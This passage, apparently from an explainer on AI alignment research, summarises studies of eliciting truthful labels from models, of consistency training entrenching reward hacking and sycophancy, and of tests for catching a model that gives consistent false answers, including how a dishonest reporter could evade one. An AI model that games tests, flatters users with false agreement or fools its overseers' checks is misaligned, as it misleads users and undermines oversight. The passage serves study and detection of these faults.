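They compared several ways of getting true-or-false labels from a model. Some used only prompts, including the bootstrapping method described earlier, which feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. Others looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true claims from false ones. One of these, contrast-consistent search, appends "yes" and "no" to each claim and looks for a direction in which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. This applies the negation rule to the model's activations instead of its answers.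 They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which finds the direction using correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and applies it to harder tasks.

In the test of salience, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. A sentence in the prompt said that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change in its tense by less than two.

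The methods failed worse on natural data. Canavan and colleagues asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the activations. On a set of news comments, most methods labelled toxicity at least as well as sexual content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

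Another test used training examples that were all or nearly all of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare sabotage among ordinary computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method without correct labels ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Easy-to-hard generalisation reached 87% with the larger model and 67% with the smaller one. On maths problems, though, contrast-consistent search did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

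The last test in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, which would be 50% if the two sets of scores had the same distribution and close to 100% for an ideal method. Every method that lacked correct labels for these tasks scored below 60%. The bootstrapping method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

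These labels are systematically wrong, so checking them against one another may not reveal the errors. The researchers could see the failures only because they had the correct labels. Combining several methods or adding easy labelled examples sometimes helped, but not reliably.

### Training a misaligned model to agree with itself

If a model's bad behaviour is consistent, training for consistency might reinforce it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and one of four faults:

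- Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the tests.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Reliance on spurious correlations, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- Sycophancy. A user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the model agrees, though it is 6.

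They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five train the model on its own answers. Of these, one chooses the answer in which the model is most confident, one ranks answers generated in different ways, one keeps answers that agree across formats, one has the model revise a draft, and one has it score its own work. The other two add a misleading cue to a prompt and train the model to respond as it does without the cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the words of the response, and activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations.

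| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer, all methods | Average change with BCT, in percentage points | Average change with ACT, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Of the four faults, sycophancy is closest to the human simulator, because the model tells people what they already believe. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is stable. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. As a rough measure of stability, Africa and Mani compared the labels that a small and a large model generated for the same prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

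BCT and ACT had reduced sycophancy in earlier studies, but those studies started with ordinary models, whose answers to prompts without a cue were mostly honest. Here, the answers without a cue were often sycophantic too, so the training reproduced that fault. Sycophancy grew mainly in models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a comparison of Llama models, it rose by an average of 19.8 points without that tuning and hardly changed with it. Developers of ordinary assistants therefore have less reason to worry about this effect.

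Africa and Mani also give a condition under which choosing among answers makes a fault worse. Suppose a method generates k answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = P(the answer is misaligned, given that its score is s).

The best of many answers tends to have a higher score than a single answer. So if η never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk never falls as k grows. If η never rises with s, the chosen answer is at most as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk never rises as k grows.

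For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random answer is then misaligned 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score seven times out of eight, so it is misaligned ⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 20% = 55% of the time.

In the experiments, however, η varied by less than ten points for most combinations of method and fault. Generating only one answer often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from a shift in the training data, because the labels a model generates for itself differ from its usual output.

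To test this, they trained models on a single answer per prompt, without any scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, but it rose by 4.2 when the method chose the most confident answer and by 7.8 when the model revised its drafts. They attribute this rise to selection and scoring. But revising a draft involves no choice among candidates, and selection would have little effect if η were flat, so the rise is still only partly explained.

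The training also had the side effect of making models more compliant with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend testing models for safety both before and after consistency training. They did not test models that deliberately deceive their overseers, but expect such behaviour to be stable too.

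### Checks from outside the model

Passing a consistency check is stronger evidence that an answer is true when false answers pass less often. Suppose an examiner thinks an answer is 70% likely to be true, and true answers pass a set of checks 95% of the time. If false answers pass 40% of the time, passing raises the probability to about 85%. If the model has a coherent false picture and its false answers also pass 95% of the time, the probability stays at 70%. The maths results above, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy in forecasting, suggest that false answers often fail in practice, but a human simulator's false answers would usually pass.

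To tell a truthful model from a consistently wrong one, an examiner needs a question that the two would answer differently and a way to find out which answer is right. Suppose a model recommends a drug trial with 200 patients and predicts an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. It also makes consistent predictions about how many patients will improve and how narrow the margin of error will be. If a large earlier trial found an effect of only 0.2, the whole account is in doubt, including the recommendation, which nobody could check directly. Consistency makes the outside fact more valuable because, when answers are tightly linked, correcting one requires changing others.

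The fact also has to be one that a human simulator would get wrong. Asking whether Paris is in France won't help, because people believe the truth. Asking about secret tampering by a trusted person is more useful, because the examiner knows something an ordinary viewer doesn't. Asking about later events is also more useful, because someone can check the answer, for example by opening the vault a week later and testing the diamond. But this may come too late to prevent the theft, and a good enough fake could fool the inspector too.

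Easy cases with known answers can rule out some wrong patterns. For example, a method that labels political leaning instead of truth will do badly on statements about which number is larger. When at least 99% of the training sequences in the computer-command experiment were safe, learning from such statements worked better than any method without correct labels, at least with the larger model. But a human simulator answers every easy case correctly, so these cases can't distinguish truth from human belief.

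Another test changes what the reporter has to translate. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares it to giving a Japanese recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. An honest translator will be confused, while a fake one will produce another plausible translation. For the vault, researchers could alter the predictor's internal workings without changing how it represents the video. A direct translator should then start giving nonsensical answers, while a human simulator should keep answering as before. Researchers can run this test without finding out where the diamond is. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a dishonest reporter could memorise what the original predictor looks like and give nonsense whenever it has changed.

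A second model can also serve as an outside check. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that different models often make different self-consistent errors, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal activations made these errors much easier to detect in three model families. This works less well for mistakes that models share, such as those on the spatial-reasoning question that 15 of 18 models failed in autumn 2026. If both models learned the same false belief from the same text, their agreement is little evidence that the belief is true, and only an observation of the world will reveal the error.
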